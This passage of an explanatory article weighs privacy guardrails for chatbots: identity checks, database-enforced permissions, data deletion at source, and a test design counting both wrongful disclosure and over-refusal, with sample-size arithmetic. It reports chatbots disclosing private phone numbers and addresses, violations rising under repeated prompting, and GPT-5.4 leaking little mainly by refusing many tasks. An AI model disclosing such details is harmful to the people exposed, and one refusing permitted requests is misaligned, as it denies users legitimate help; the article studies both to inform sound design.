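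Documents are harder to fake, but asking for them creates its own privacy risks. A journalist would have to tell the provider both who she is and whom she is investigating. If the provider stored this information, it would become a new target for hackers and lawyers. Some legitimate users, such as someone who has fled an abusive home without their papers, couldn't pass the check.

People looking for their own details might be able to prove their identity without documents. A chatbot could send a code to the phone number it has found and show the results only to a user who enters it. But an abusive partner with access to the phone could pass this check. The check would also fail when the number is out of date. ChatGPT found an old number for Novak, who would not have received the code, and it might have gone to a stranger.

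### Permissions set by the operator

When a chatbot uses a business's own records, the business can check who the user is without asking them to explain their request. If a customer has logged in, the database can return only that customer's orders. The bot then can't reveal anyone else's order history, however the customer words the request, because it never receives that data.

OpenAI (2026) published proposals from participants in a privacy hackathon in Dublin. In one, when someone asks a question in ordinary language, the system applies that person's access rights to the model's database query, so it returns only what they may see. Another ties an agent's permissions to a purpose, so the agent could use an address to deliver a parcel but not to write a marketing email. OpenAI did not endorse these ideas or report any tests of them.

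The database, rather than the model, should enforce permissions. Legitimate customers could then still access their own records. Telling the model to protect confidential records worked poorly in the customer-service tests. The proposal puts the user's access credential in the model's instructions, which is risky if the model can repeat or ignore it.

Permissions don't help much when the right to see a record depends on the reason for looking. A call-centre worker may need access to any customer's address but shouldn't look up a former partner's. Public web pages have no equivalent permissions, because every visitor sees the same page. An operator can still limit searches to certain sites, such as a bank's own help pages, but then the bot won't answer questions that need other sources.

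### Removing information at its source

Deleting a person's address from the web can keep every chatbot and search engine from finding it, while a guardrail restricts only the chatbot it is built into. Deletion also doesn't depend on inferring why a user is asking for the address.

California's Delete Act lets residents use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered data broker, which is much easier than contacting hundreds of companies separately. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and delete the data those requests cover. But the law applies only to California residents, and brokers can keep information it treats as publicly available, which can include an address in a property record.

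Of 578 brokers registered in California, 31 (about 5%) reported sharing data with generative AI developers or selling it to them. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much data they supplied. It is also a poor measure of live retrieval, because a chatbot can read a broker's public page without a deal between the companies. For example, Grok's answers to Futurism cited a broker, but that doesn't mean the broker had sold data to xAI.

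Providers' removal forms are narrower still. OpenAI's form can keep someone's details out of ChatGPT's answers, but it has no effect on Grok or on the page where the details appear. People can ask Google to remove search results that show their phone number or home address, but the pages stay online. Novak's old number was in a government PDF, so a request to data brokers wouldn't have removed it either.

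*Profiling for Pennies* describes cases where AI systems still displayed profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. Archives and copies can also keep old pages available. Someone who wants an address removed may therefore need to contact the original publisher, data brokers, search engines and chatbot providers, and check again later.

After removal, people with a legitimate need for the address, such as a process server or a long-lost relative, may no longer find it anywhere. But the person whose address it is chose to remove it, whereas a chatbot's refusal relies on an assumption about what that person would want.

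### A test that counts both errors

A company choosing between these designs needs to measure wrongful disclosure and over-refusal together. *Capable but Careless* found that GPT-5.4 leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused so many tasks.

A fair test would use pairs of similar requests, one that the provider's rules allow and one that they forbid. One request might ask for the number a fictional physiotherapist gives to patients, and the other for her private mobile number. Both numbers should appear on test pages, so that a failed search isn't mistaken for a successful guardrail. Reviewers should agree on which requests are allowed before the test begins, so that they can't adjust the rules to fit the results.

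Each conversation should last several turns, with search and other tools switched on. The provider would run three versions:

| Conversation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A forbidden request with natural follow-ups, including accepting any offer | Wrongful disclosure |
| The same forbidden request, repeated unchanged for the same number of turns | Disclosure from repetition alone |
| The matching allowed request, with similar follow-ups | Over-refusal |

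The repeated request is a control, without which a company might blame follow-ups for disclosures that would have happened anyway after enough attempts. In a test of GPT-5 on 40 tasks, privacy violations rose from 9.6% to 25.1% when researchers ran the same prompt five times, according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026).

The test also needs to be large enough. To compare two disclosure rates, p₁ and p₂, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of conversations per condition is approximately

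n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling a rate of 2% from one of 4% therefore takes

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

conversations per condition. Comparing two designs with all three versions would take about 6,840. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,820 per condition. OpenAI's deep research test had 255 prompts, and with that many per condition, a company would have only about a 26% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4%.

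These figures apply only if the conversations are independent. If a company runs ten conversations about each invented person, the results for the same person will probably be similar. If the correlation between them were 0.1 (a made-up figure), the company would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many conversations, or about 2,170 per condition.

A company that knows both error rates still has to decide whether preventing some disclosures justifies refusing more legitimate requests. Suppose a new design cuts wrongful disclosure from 4% to 2% of forbidden requests but raises over-refusal from 5% to 8% of allowed ones. If 3% of requests are forbidden, then for every 1,000 requests the design prevents 0.6 disclosures and causes about 29 extra refusals. The design is worth using if a disclosure does more than about 49 times as much harm as an over-refusal.

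If only 0.3% of requests are forbidden, the same design causes about 500 extra refusals for each disclosure it prevents. A guardrail that suits a people-search product could therefore be a poor choice for a restaurant's booking assistant, even if it scores the same in both tests.
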